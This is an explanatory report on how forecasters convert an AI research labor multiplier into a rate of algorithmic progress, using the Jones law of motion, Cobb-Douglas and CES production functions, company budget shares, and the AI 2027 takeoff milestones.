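# Converting an AI research labor multiplier into a rate of algorithmic progress

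## What is being converted, and the basic equation

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and sort through results when building new systems, and some publish estimates of how much this helps their research staff. These estimates are expressed as a labor multiplier, U, which means that the staff with AI get as much done as they would with U times the labor and no AI. Forecasters care more about how fast the algorithms behind AI improve, because that affects how soon much more capable systems will arrive. They therefore need to convert U into a rate of algorithmic progress, for example to estimate how much faster algorithms improve if AI doubles effective research labor.

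An AI tool that doubles researchers' labor probably makes algorithmic progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and the tool doesn't give them more chips. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa guesses that research and development at the AI company Anthropic would go twice as fast only once AI had multiplied its researchers' labor by about 3.5. Other forecasters get different figures. Most start from the same equation, which growth economists wrote down in the 1990s to describe technological progress in general, but they put different numbers into it.

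### Algorithmic efficiency and its growth

A developer can build a more capable model by using more computing power (compute) for training, or by getting more out of the compute it has. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures progress in getting more out of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the compute needed for the same result halves. In the paper's example, the training time needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

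Researchers often multiply A by the physical compute of a training run and call the product effective compute. Doubling A on the same chips therefore gives a company the same effective compute as using twice the chips with the old algorithms. The word "algorithmic" is a little loose. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress" because, he argues, much of the gain probably comes from better training data.

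Ho describes two ways to estimate how fast A grows. The first is to pick a level of capability, plot the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. Aaron Scher did this in 2025, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did it as a check on its main method. The second is to write down a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time, and fit it to data on many systems at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used this method.

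Both approaches have little data to work with. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long-term trend. A trend fitted to only a few models can be absurdly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which annualizes to a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. Statistical models avoid this problem but require stronger assumptions. Ho concedes that one of his own statistical models falsely assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date. He also notes Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower as a result.

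*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) trained small models with older and newer methods and measured directly how much less compute the newer methods needed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four published estimates. It gave the most weight to the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science benchmark, which differs somewhat from the fall in training compute.

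| Estimate | Method | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model, lines on a graph | 3x (95% interval 1.5x to 64x) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3x (95% interval 2x to 40x) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Statistical model | 6x (2x to 50x across model families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Lines on a graph | 10x median (2x to 400x) |
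| Scher | Lines on a graph | 16x median |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated | 2.1x |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5x (1.5x to 7.5x) |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgment, including post-training | 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study. Modelers commonly use 3x. Ho argues for a figure nearer 10x, based largely on newer data and on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner, but he says his guess might change from day to day. A range of 3x to 10x covers most of the central estimates, though the experimental estimates are lower.

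Gundlach and colleagues also found that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. Compared with the older type of network it displaced, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extrapolating to the scale of frontier models, they attributed 88% of the gains (in logarithms) to changes of this kind. If so, much of the measured growth in A is a by-product of larger training runs, and extra research labor would not speed that part up. The 88% figure is uncertain because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments left out post-training and relied on the literature for the gains from better data. But it is a reason to suspect that any model in which research effort alone drives A overstates the effect of labor.

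### Faster researchers and more researchers

A labor multiplier of 2 can mean that everyone works twice as fast or that there are twice as many people. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes the two by asking what a company would accept in exchange for giving up its AI tools.

A company's serial labor multiplier is the factor by which all its employees would have to speed up for the company to be indifferent between that speedup and having AI. A serial multiplier of 4 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having all its staff do four hours' work in every hour, whether they are in meetings, thinking or at the keyboard. The parallel labor multiplier is the factor by which the company's staff would instead have to grow to make up for giving up AI, if the new people resembled the current ones in skill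 and in knowledge of the company.

Suppose a team of 50 needs twelve weeks to develop a new training method in four rounds, and the design of each round depends on the results of the one before. With a serial multiplier of 2, the same 50 people finish in six weeks, not counting the time the computers need. With a parallel multiplier of 2, the team has 100 people, who can try more variants in each round and may need fewer rounds, but they can't design the third round until they have the results of the second. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives the more extreme example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it, because they would have to find, build and test the improvements in sequence.

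Greenblatt and Eli Lifland examine the same contrast by removing labor instead of adding it in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025). They imagine NormalCorp, which resembles a future frontier AI company, and SlowCorp, which has a fiftieth of the serial time, a fifth of the workforce and no researchers of above-median ability. Readers who think SlowCorp would fall far behind have a reason to expect a large acceleration when AI gives a normal company more time and a larger, more capable workforce, while those who think it would roughly keep up should expect little. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that this inference can fail if the effects of losing and gaining labor are not symmetric.

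Greenblatt considers a parallel multiplier much less useful than a serial one of the same size. He also warns against two other figures that people call productivity gains, neither of which is a value of U. The first is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This overstates the gain because staff with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. An employee who would need a month to redo that work without AI might never have started most of it. The second is the fraction of the work that AI does. When AI does 90% of the work, the gain may fall well short of a tenfold serial speed-up because people still spend time learning enough about a task to tell the AI what to do.

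### Building the equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research turns into better technology. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion. Jones used it for the productivity of whole economies, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. It is easiest to follow if one builds it up from a simpler version:

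dA/dt = θ · R

Here dA/dt is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises, R is research effort, and θ is a constant that converts units of effort into units of efficiency. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement.

This version leaves out the algorithms that researchers already have. Most improvements are proportional: a trick that cuts training compute by a tenth is worth more, in units of A, when A is already high. On that ground alone dA/dt should rise in step with A. Working against it, researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Tadepalli gives two examples from language models, the removal of duplicate text from training data and the correction of the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Each was a large gain that nobody can make again. A single exponent covers both effects:

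dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R

If β were zero, constant research effort would make A grow at a constant percentage rate. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as A rises, and each doubling of A divides the growth rate from a given effort by 2^β.

The last addition concerns people who work side by side. Two teams may try the same idea without knowing it, or run an experiment that the other's result has just made pointless. Economists call this stepping on toes, and they raise research effort to a power λ, usually somewhat below 1, to allow for it:

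dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

R is still a single quantity, although AI research uses at least two quite different inputs. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the matter, researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore write research effort as a function of both:

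R = F(K, L)

K is experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, excluding final training runs and serving customers. L is labor. AI assistance changes labor from L to U·L.

### Two forms for combining labor and compute

The simplest choice for F is a fixed-power function, which economists know as Cobb–Douglas:

F = K^(1−α) · L^α

The labor exponent α lies between 0 and 1. One percent more labor raises research effort by α percent, and one percent more compute raises it by 1−α percent. The exponents add up to 1 for a reason that Greenblatt spells out. If every employee went X times faster and experiment compute also grew X-fold, research should go X times faster too, much as a film shown at double speed ends in half the time. (He sets aside a small correction, since X times as many chips are not quite as good as chips that run X times faster.)

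A fixed-power function has a built-in assumption about substitution. However scarce compute becomes relative to labor, another one percent of labor always adds the same α percent. A more general form, the CES function, drops this. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution, and the elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can take the place of the other:

F = [(1−α) · K^ρ + α · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

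In this form, α is a weight that equals the labor exponent at the starting point if K and L are scaled to equal 1 before AI arrives. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the formula becomes the fixed-power function. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, so researchers short of chips can compensate by designing experiments more carefully or choosing better ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labor alone cannot raise research effort above a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, depending on the model specification.

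The choice of σ hardly matters for small multipliers. Suppose labor and compute have equal weight, compute stays fixed and labor doubles. Research effort then rises by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if σ is 1, and 1.46 if σ is 2. If labor instead rises tenfold, the corresponding factors are 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, and with σ at 0.5 even infinite labor would only double research effort. So two forecasters could agree about AI's present effect on research and still differ greatly about what happens once AI does most of the research.

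### From labor multiplier to progress multiplier

For the fixed-power case the conversion takes three lines. Set λ to 1 for now, and divide the equation by A so that the left-hand side becomes a growth rate. Without AI, efficiency grows at the rate

θ · A^(−β) · K^(1−α) · L^α

With AI, at the same moment and with the same experiment compute, it grows at

θ · A^(−β) · K^(1−α) · (U·L)^α

The algorithmic progress multiplier S is the second rate divided by the first. Everything cancels except the labor multiplier and its exponent:

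S = U^α

Setting λ to 1 suits a serial multiplier, because researchers who work twice as fast don't get in each other's way any more than before. A parallel multiplier does increase this interference, so λ stays in the exponent and S = U^(αλ).

If U = 2 and α = 0.5, then S is the square root of 2, or about 1.41, so AI that doubles effective labor makes algorithms improve 41% faster. A year's worth of algorithmic progress then takes about eight and a half months. To double the rate of progress, AI would have to multiply labor by 4.

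S multiplies a growth rate, so it acts as an exponent on the yearly growth factor. If efficiency would otherwise grow 3x in a year, a multiplier of 1.41 fits 1.41 years of ordinary progress into that year, and efficiency grows by 3^1.41, or about 4.7x. With the same multiplier, 10x growth becomes about 26x. It is easy to multiply the growth factor by S instead, which in the first example would wrongly give 4.2x.

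Computing S does not require knowing whether algorithms improve 3x or 10x a year, how many researchers a company employs, or how fast ideas are getting harder to find. All the difficulty is in estimating U and α.

Tadepalli objects to treating research labor as a single quantity, because that would mean enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible. His own model divides research into tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do at all. Cunningham and colleagues keep a single measure of research effort, mainly so they can use the historical record of human research to predict the effect of AI research, but they think it far from obvious how people, AI and experiment compute combine. The objection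 has considerable force against a U estimated by counting copies of a model, but less against one based on a company's own indifference point, as in Greenblatt's definitions, because a company answering honestly would already allow for the tasks where AI is no help.

### Algorithms and AI progress as a whole

Better algorithms are only part of the reason that AI improves. Training runs also get larger, and AI that helps researchers does not directly supply more chips. If s is the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms, only that share speeds up:

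Overall progress multiplier = s · S + (1−s)

Greenblatt puts s at about two thirds. If doubling research labor gives an S of 1.41, overall progress is then 1.28 times as fast as it would be without AI.

The value of s depends on the growth rates that dropped out of the formula for S. Cunningham and colleagues assume, as most modelers do, that capability depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. The logarithmic growth rate of a product is the sum of the rates of its factors, so s is the rate for efficiency divided by that sum. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. If efficiency grows 3x a year, s is about 0.41, and if it grows 10x, s is about 0.59. Greenblatt's two thirds would fit efficiency growth of 10x and compute growth of only about 3.2x. That may be closer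 to what has happened recently, since Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

These differences can double the labor multiplier required. To double overall progress with s at two thirds, S has to reach 2.5, which takes a labor multiplier of about 6 at α = 0.5. With s at 0.41, S has to reach almost 3.5, which takes a labor multiplier of about 12. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the split between algorithms and compute is also blurred, because part of what the formula counts as algorithmic progress would stop if training runs stopped growing.

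S compares progress with and without AI help at a single moment, and it may not last. Greenblatt notes that his own rule covers instantaneous progress and sets diminishing returns aside. Suppose a company keeps S at 1.41 for a year in which efficiency would otherwise have tripled. By the end, its algorithms are about 1.6 times as efficient as they would have been, but it has used up more of the easy ideas, so the same research effort produces less growth than it would have at the old level, by a factor of 1.6^β. The AI will probably also have improved, which raises U. The company may also have bought more chips, because, as Tadepalli points out in his piece on Anthropic, faster researchers give it a strong reason to expand experiment compute. The change in the pace of progress from one year to the next combines all of these effects, so it can be well above or below U^α even if the formula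 is exactly right at every moment.

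## The fixed-power rule for labor and compute

In the formula S = U^α, the labor exponent α decides how much a given labor multiplier is worth. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a value for it in April 2026, in the Redwood Research post that also separates serial from parallel multipliers. He thinks the rate of algorithmic progress is roughly proportional to

(serial labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

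so his α is 0.55. He calls this a simplified version of a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, with somewhat different constants. He offers no data for the constants, and he also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible".

### What the two powers imply

The powers sum to 1 because research should go X times faster when staff work X times faster and experiments run X times faster. If the powers summed to 0.9, a company whose people and computers all ran ten times faster would get only 7.9 times as much done in a day, although only the speed of its work had changed. The argument doesn't extend to a company with ten times as many people, because some of them would duplicate each other's work.

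Since the exponents on labor and compute have a fixed sum, choosing the labor exponent α also sets the compute exponent. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling the speed of the staff raises the rate of algorithmic progress by 46%, and doubling experiment compute raises it by 37%. A company that lost half its experiment compute could maintain its rate of progress if AI made its staff 1.76 times as fast. If α were 0.3, the staff would have to be about five times as fast.

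Greenblatt's worked example uses a labor multiplier of 4, the productivity gain that Anthropic had reported from a survey of its staff. He doubts that the true serial multiplier is anywhere near that high, but he wants to know what would follow if it were. Experiment compute stays the same, so only labor changes:

S = 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

With his share of two thirds for algorithms, overall progress goes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast.

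S has to reach 2.5 for overall progress to double, which is Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. This requires a labor multiplier of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

### Changing the labor exponent

The same steps with Greenblatt's other two exponents give very different answers.

| α | S at U = 2 | S at U = 4 | Overall progress at U = 4 | U that doubles algorithmic progress | U that doubles overall progress |
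|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.46 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

At α = 0.7, a fourfold labor multiplier more than doubles the pace of AI progress. At α = 0.3, it raises the pace by about a third, and staff would have to work 21 times as fast to double it. Two people who agree on U but assume different values of α could therefore disagree about whether a company had crossed a threshold of 2.

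The disagreement grows with U. The ratio of S at α = 0.7 to S at α = 0.3 is U^0.4, which is 1.3 for a labor multiplier of 2, 1.7 for 4 and 3.9 for 30. The multiplier needed to reach a target is even more sensitive to α, because it equals the target value of S raised to the power 1/α. At α = 0.55, doubling overall progress takes a labor multiplier of 5.3. Lowering α to 0.3 quadruples that multiplier, while raising α to 0.7 reduces it by only about 30%. If α is uncertain, the bigger risk is therefore underestimating the labor needed for a doubling.

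Other forecasters have picked similar values. Thomas Kwa's guess that a labor multiplier of about 3.5 would double the pace at Anthropic corresponds to an α of 0.55. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, raises research compute to the power 0.5, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Gan calls this value illustrative, and Kwa's and Greenblatt's figures are not measurements either.

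### Estimating the exponent from a company's budget

Outsiders can estimate α from a company's spending. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which research effort rises when that input increases by one percent, so labor's elasticity is α. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that, if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs that will produce a given amount of research, and research effort has constant returns to scale, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending.

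To see why, let w be the cost of a unit of labor and p the cost of a unit of experiment compute. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on labor adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the company could move money from one to the other and get the same research for less. Each price is therefore proportional to the effort that one more unit adds:

w = μ · ∂R/∂L and p = μ · ∂R/∂K

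where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. Substituting these into labor's share of spending, μ cancels:

wL / (wL + pK) = (L · ∂R/∂L) / (L · ∂R/∂L + K · ∂R/∂K)

Constant returns mean that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. By Euler's theorem, the denominator on the right then equals R, so the share is (L/R) · ∂R/∂L, the definition of α. Cunningham and colleagues point out that assuming constant returns loses no generality here, because R is only an index. Any loss from duplicated effort can be included in λ, the parallel exponent.

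OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labor's share of the total was 0.41, below Greenblatt's 0.55 but within the range he considers plausible. With α at 0.41, a labor multiplier of 4 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling overall progress requires a labor multiplier of about 9.

The gap between 0.41 and 0.55 is weaker evidence against Greenblatt than it looks. Suppose α was 0.55. One percent more labor would have cost OpenAI $7 million and raised research effort by 0.55%, while one percent more compute would have cost $10 million and raised it by 0.45%. An extra dollar would therefore have raised research effort about 1.75 times as much if spent on labor rather than compute, and the best split of the same budget would have moved $235 million from compute to labor. But this would have raised research effort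 by only 4%, and a company growing as fast as OpenAI could easily miss a gain of that size. If α was 0.3, the gain from the best split would have been 3%. An α of 0.7 is harder to reconcile with the budget, because OpenAI could then have had 18% more research effort for the same money.

A larger uncertainty is how much compute to count. OpenAI reportedly spent a further $3 billion on compute for training in 2024, and some of what it called training may have been experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments took 90%. If 90% of the combined $4 billion was experiment compute, labor's share was 0.16. With that share, a labor multiplier of 4 speeds up algorithmic progress by 25%, and doubling overall progress would take a multiplier of nearly 300.

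Other figures fall between these two. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 allow a rough check. All its employees together cost $1.7 billion in one quarter (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Two quarters at that rate would be 35% of the $9.74 billion that R&D World reports the company spent on research and development in the first half of the year. Excluding employees who do no research would lower that share, and excluding final training runs and data purchases would raise it. A better estimate would require Anthropic to split its compute and infrastructure expense between research and serving customers. That expense was $8.945 billion for the half-year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows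 $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*).

### When spending is a poor guide

The cost-share method assumes that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. AI companies can't do this with researchers. Few people have the skills, new staff take up the time of those who train and manage them, and a company that offers more to attract one person may have to raise the pay of people it already employs. Hiring another researcher therefore costs the company more than that researcher's salary. The company stops hiring while researchers are still worth more than their pay, so labor's share of spending ends up below α.

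Other distortions push the estimate in the same direction. AI companies pay their staff largely in equity, which salary figures can leave out. They may also buy chips to serve future customers, or to prepare for when AI can do most of the research, rather than for this year's experiments. Some salaries go to people who do no research, which has the opposite effect. Compute is also hard to price when a company gets it through a partnership with an investor, as Anthropic has done with Amazon.

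Another difficulty is that Greenblatt's 0.55 applies to serial labor, meaning how fast researchers work. A company can't hire researchers who think twice as fast, so it hires more of them, and they partly duplicate each other's work. This duplication alone could explain a labor share of 0.41. Suppose that N times as many researchers get only as much done as the original number working N^0.57 times as fast, and that extra chips have no such loss. With a power of 0.55 on speed, a company that minimized its costs would then spend 41% of its budget on labor. Duplication alone can't plausibly explain a share of 0.16, because ten times as many researchers would have to get no more done than the original number working 1.4 times as fast. To keep α at 0.55 with a share that low, one also has to suppose that hiring was severely constrained or that much of the pay is missing from the figures.

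Salaries also exclude spending on the AI systems that now do part of the work. This spending buys research labor, but it appears in the accounts as compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate input from experiment compute and have found no data on its size. It is probably growing fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. An estimate of α from salaries alone is therefore less reliable for 2026 than for 2024.

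Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending is informative even when a company fails to minimize its costs, because it reflects what the company thinks each input is worth. If so, the budgets give some reason to put α below 0.55, but they are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.6, given hiring limits and uncertainty about which compute to count.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct method, a survey in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Suppose a manager answered 1.4 times for researchers and 1.3 times for compute. Then α, labor's share of the combined logarithmic gain, would be ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.3), or about 0.56. Under the fixed-power form, doubling both would give 1.4 × 1.3, or 1.82 times the progress, so the third answer would test that form. A higher answer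 would suggest that labor and compute are complements, and a lower one that they are substitutes. Managers would be estimating the effect of extra people rather than faster ones, so α would still need adjusting before anyone applied it to a serial multiplier. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment that gave teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, but acknowledge that it would be expensive.

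### How far the rule extends

Greenblatt offers his rule for changes in labor or compute of less than about 30x and warns that the relationship could look quite different beyond that. At a labor multiplier of 30 with no extra compute, the rule makes algorithmic progress 6.5 times as fast and overall progress 4.7 times as fast. The formula has no upper limit, so every further tenfold increase in labor multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by about 3.5, no matter how little compute the researchers have.

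Strong complementarity between labor and compute would impose a limit, but Greenblatt has argued from the history of the field that the two are not strong complements. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments varied by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. The number of researchers at the frontier varied by only three or four orders of magnitude, and their effective serial labor by perhaps two. If the inputs were strong complements, he reasons, the scarcer one should at some point have become a hard bottleneck, and adding more of the other would have been almost worthless. But companies have kept paying for both. He adds that strong complementarity should have shrunk compute's share of research budgets as chips got cheaper, and he thinks this plainly hasn't happened.

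Greenblatt also makes an argument like the one about SlowCorp. He expects that a company with OpenAI's resources might progress about ten times more slowly if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher only matched OpenAI's median technical employee. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for faster and better researchers to stop adding value at exactly the level today's companies have reached.

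The historical argument is strong against a model in which the second input is raw computing power, but weaker if researchers mainly need experiments close in size to the best current models. Those experiments have required more compute as the models have grown, so the number a company can run has changed far less than its stock of chips. In that case compute could still be a bottleneck, and the rule would overstate S by more and more as U rises. With Greenblatt's weights and σ set at 0.5 in the CES function that Whitfill and Wu use, S is 1.70 instead of 2.14 at a labor multiplier of 4, and 2.1 instead of 6.5 at a multiplier of 30.

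## How AI 2027 and its successor model set the progress multiplier

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. A supplement by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave the scenario's progress multipliers as a handful of round numbers, from 5 for an AI that can do all of a company's coding to 2,000 for superintelligence. In December 2025 the group replaced these numbers with a set of equations, in which faster coding speeds up progress less. Greenblatt simplified this later model into his fixed-power rule.

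### The milestones of the 2025 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define the "AI R&D progress multiplier" as the number of weeks of research without AI help that would match one week with it. Neither side may scale up its training compute by more than about 1%, so this is the algorithmic progress multiplier, S, rather than the speed-up of AI progress as a whole. The company without AI help can still run experiments on AI systems and generate training data with them, but it can't have them write code or choose experiments. Both sides have the staff and chips that earlier trends would have given them, so a company doesn't change its multiplier by hiring fewer people once AI does the work.

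| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the company's best programmer, 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best AI researcher, with the same speed and number of copies | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research better than the best human's by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company | 250 |
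| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 |

A simulation raised the multiplier smoothly from one value to the next. With no growth in training compute, its median time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year.

### Why a superhuman coder was worth 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments (including interpreting their results) and carrying them out. They suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next, so research as a whole would speed up far less. To estimate the overall speedup, they list what a company could do with almost unlimited coding labor and the same chips.

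The largest item is the freedom to move compute between projects. Suppose a company's most important team has 20% of the chips. Giving it all the chips today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If writing code took almost no time, the team could go about five times as fast, and the company could give all its chips to whichever project mattered most that week. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would speed up research by 1.5x to 3x. They guess a further 1.2x to 2x from running smaller experiments, 1.2x to 2x from wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs, and 1.1x to 1.5x from more elaborate experiments that test several variables at once. They also apply a factor of 0.8 to 1 because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

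The guesses multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. They had left out any help the coder might give in choosing experiments, and including it would raise the figure, but they also noticed that the same method gave an implausible 417 for the superhuman AI researcher.

All the gains on the list come from getting more out of a fixed stock of chips, so the estimate accounts for limited experiment compute. But people seem to overestimate a speed-up when they combine estimates of its separate effects. In March 2024, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies estimated how much faster progress would be if each of their colleagues had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates had a geometric mean of about 5x. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the same people's estimates of the separate effects, the mean was 14x.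 If the list for the superhuman coder has a similar bias, its multiplier of 5 is too high.

### Why a superhuman researcher was worth 25

For the next milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland set the 417 aside and used a calculation that handles compute more explicitly. It starts by replacing every employee with a digital copy who works 30 times faster. The chips run no faster, so in what feels like a month to the copies, the company gets a thirtieth of its former monthly compute. The speed-up is therefore 30 multiplied by the fraction of its pace that research would keep with a thirtieth of the compute.

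There was little evidence for that fraction. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that losing 90% of their compute would slow their research to 60% of its current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, reasoning that work at the frontier needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtyfold cut in compute. Thirty times 0.22 is 6.6, which they rounded to 7.

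Greenblatt's fixed-power rule gives almost the same answer, since 30^0.55 is 6.5. This agreement shouldn't add much confidence, because the 40% was a guess and Greenblatt was simplifying the same group's later model. With the poll's figure of 60%, the labor exponent would be 0.78 and the speed-up 14. A larger poll, of 185 people on Twitter, also suggests that research depends less on compute than the forecast assumed. It asked about having ten times more compute, and the median answer was a speed-up of between 1.2x and 2x. A fixed-power function that fits the 40% figure would predict 2.5x. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that the Twitter respondents' work needed less compute than work at the frontier, though it seemed to need more than the safety researchers' did.

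Three adjustments turn the sped-up staff into superhuman researchers. Having thirty times as many workers multiplies progress by 3 (90% interval 1.5 to 6), because someone can watch every experiment as it runs and put more thought into the design of the next one. Making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. This figure is based on the answers of eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose median estimate was that a company of its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as a company of its median people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company lies halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Finally, a workforce of near-identical copies loses the benefit of diversity, so they multiplied by a factor between 0.25 and 0.95. After all three adjustments, the progress multiplier is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

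The March 2024 survey led to nearly the same number. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled its direct answer of 5x because only about half of AI progress came from algorithms. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for researcher quality, which gave 24. They found the agreement surprising and chose 25. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both use the 2.5 factor.

The multipliers for the higher milestones are based on even less evidence. In the survey of eight, the median estimate of the gap between the best and the median researchers, counting only skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, was 3.25x. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. For superintelligence it rises by a further factor of 8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a rough estimate.

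A disclaimer added to the AI 2027 forecast in December 2025 states that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. It calls such judgment necessary because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### From coding labor to experiments

The AI Futures Model, which the group released at the end of December 2025, calculates the multiplier from quantities that change as AI improves, starting with coding labor. The model divides coding into many tasks. As AI becomes more capable, it can do more of them, and programmers move to the tasks that remain. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/3, so those that still need people limit total coding labor. If AI could do 90% of the tasks in effectively unlimited amounts and people concentrated on the remaining 10%, total coding labor would rise about 32-fold.

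Multiplying the quantity of coding labor helps less than multiplying coding speed by the same factor, so the model takes the square root of the increase in quantity to get the equivalent increase in speed. A 32-fold increase in coding labor therefore counts as coding about 5.6 times as fast.

Coding speed, C, and experiment compute, K, then combine in a CES function to give the output of experiments, X:

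X = [(1−α) · K^(0.65ρ) + α · C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All quantities equal 1 before AI help. Compute is raised to the power of 0.65, so doubling the number of chips multiplies the compute term by only 1.57. The central value of ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, so labor and compute are mild complements.

Research effort is the output of experiments multiplied by research taste, T, the skill with which a company chooses its experiments and learns from them. Effort raises algorithmic efficiency through the Jones equation:

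dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · T · X

The central value of β is 0.315. As in the simpler version, β cancels from a comparison made at a single moment, so the algorithmic progress multiplier is the gain in taste times the gain in experiments:

S = (T with AI / T without) × (X with AI / X without)

Four parameters do most to determine S and how it grows.

| Parameter | Central value in December 2025 | Spread |
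|---|---|---|
| Research speed after a tenfold cut in experiment compute | About 0.36 of normal | 0.2 to 1 in the poll used for AI 2027 |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labor | About 15 times normal | 2.0 to 201 (90% interval) |
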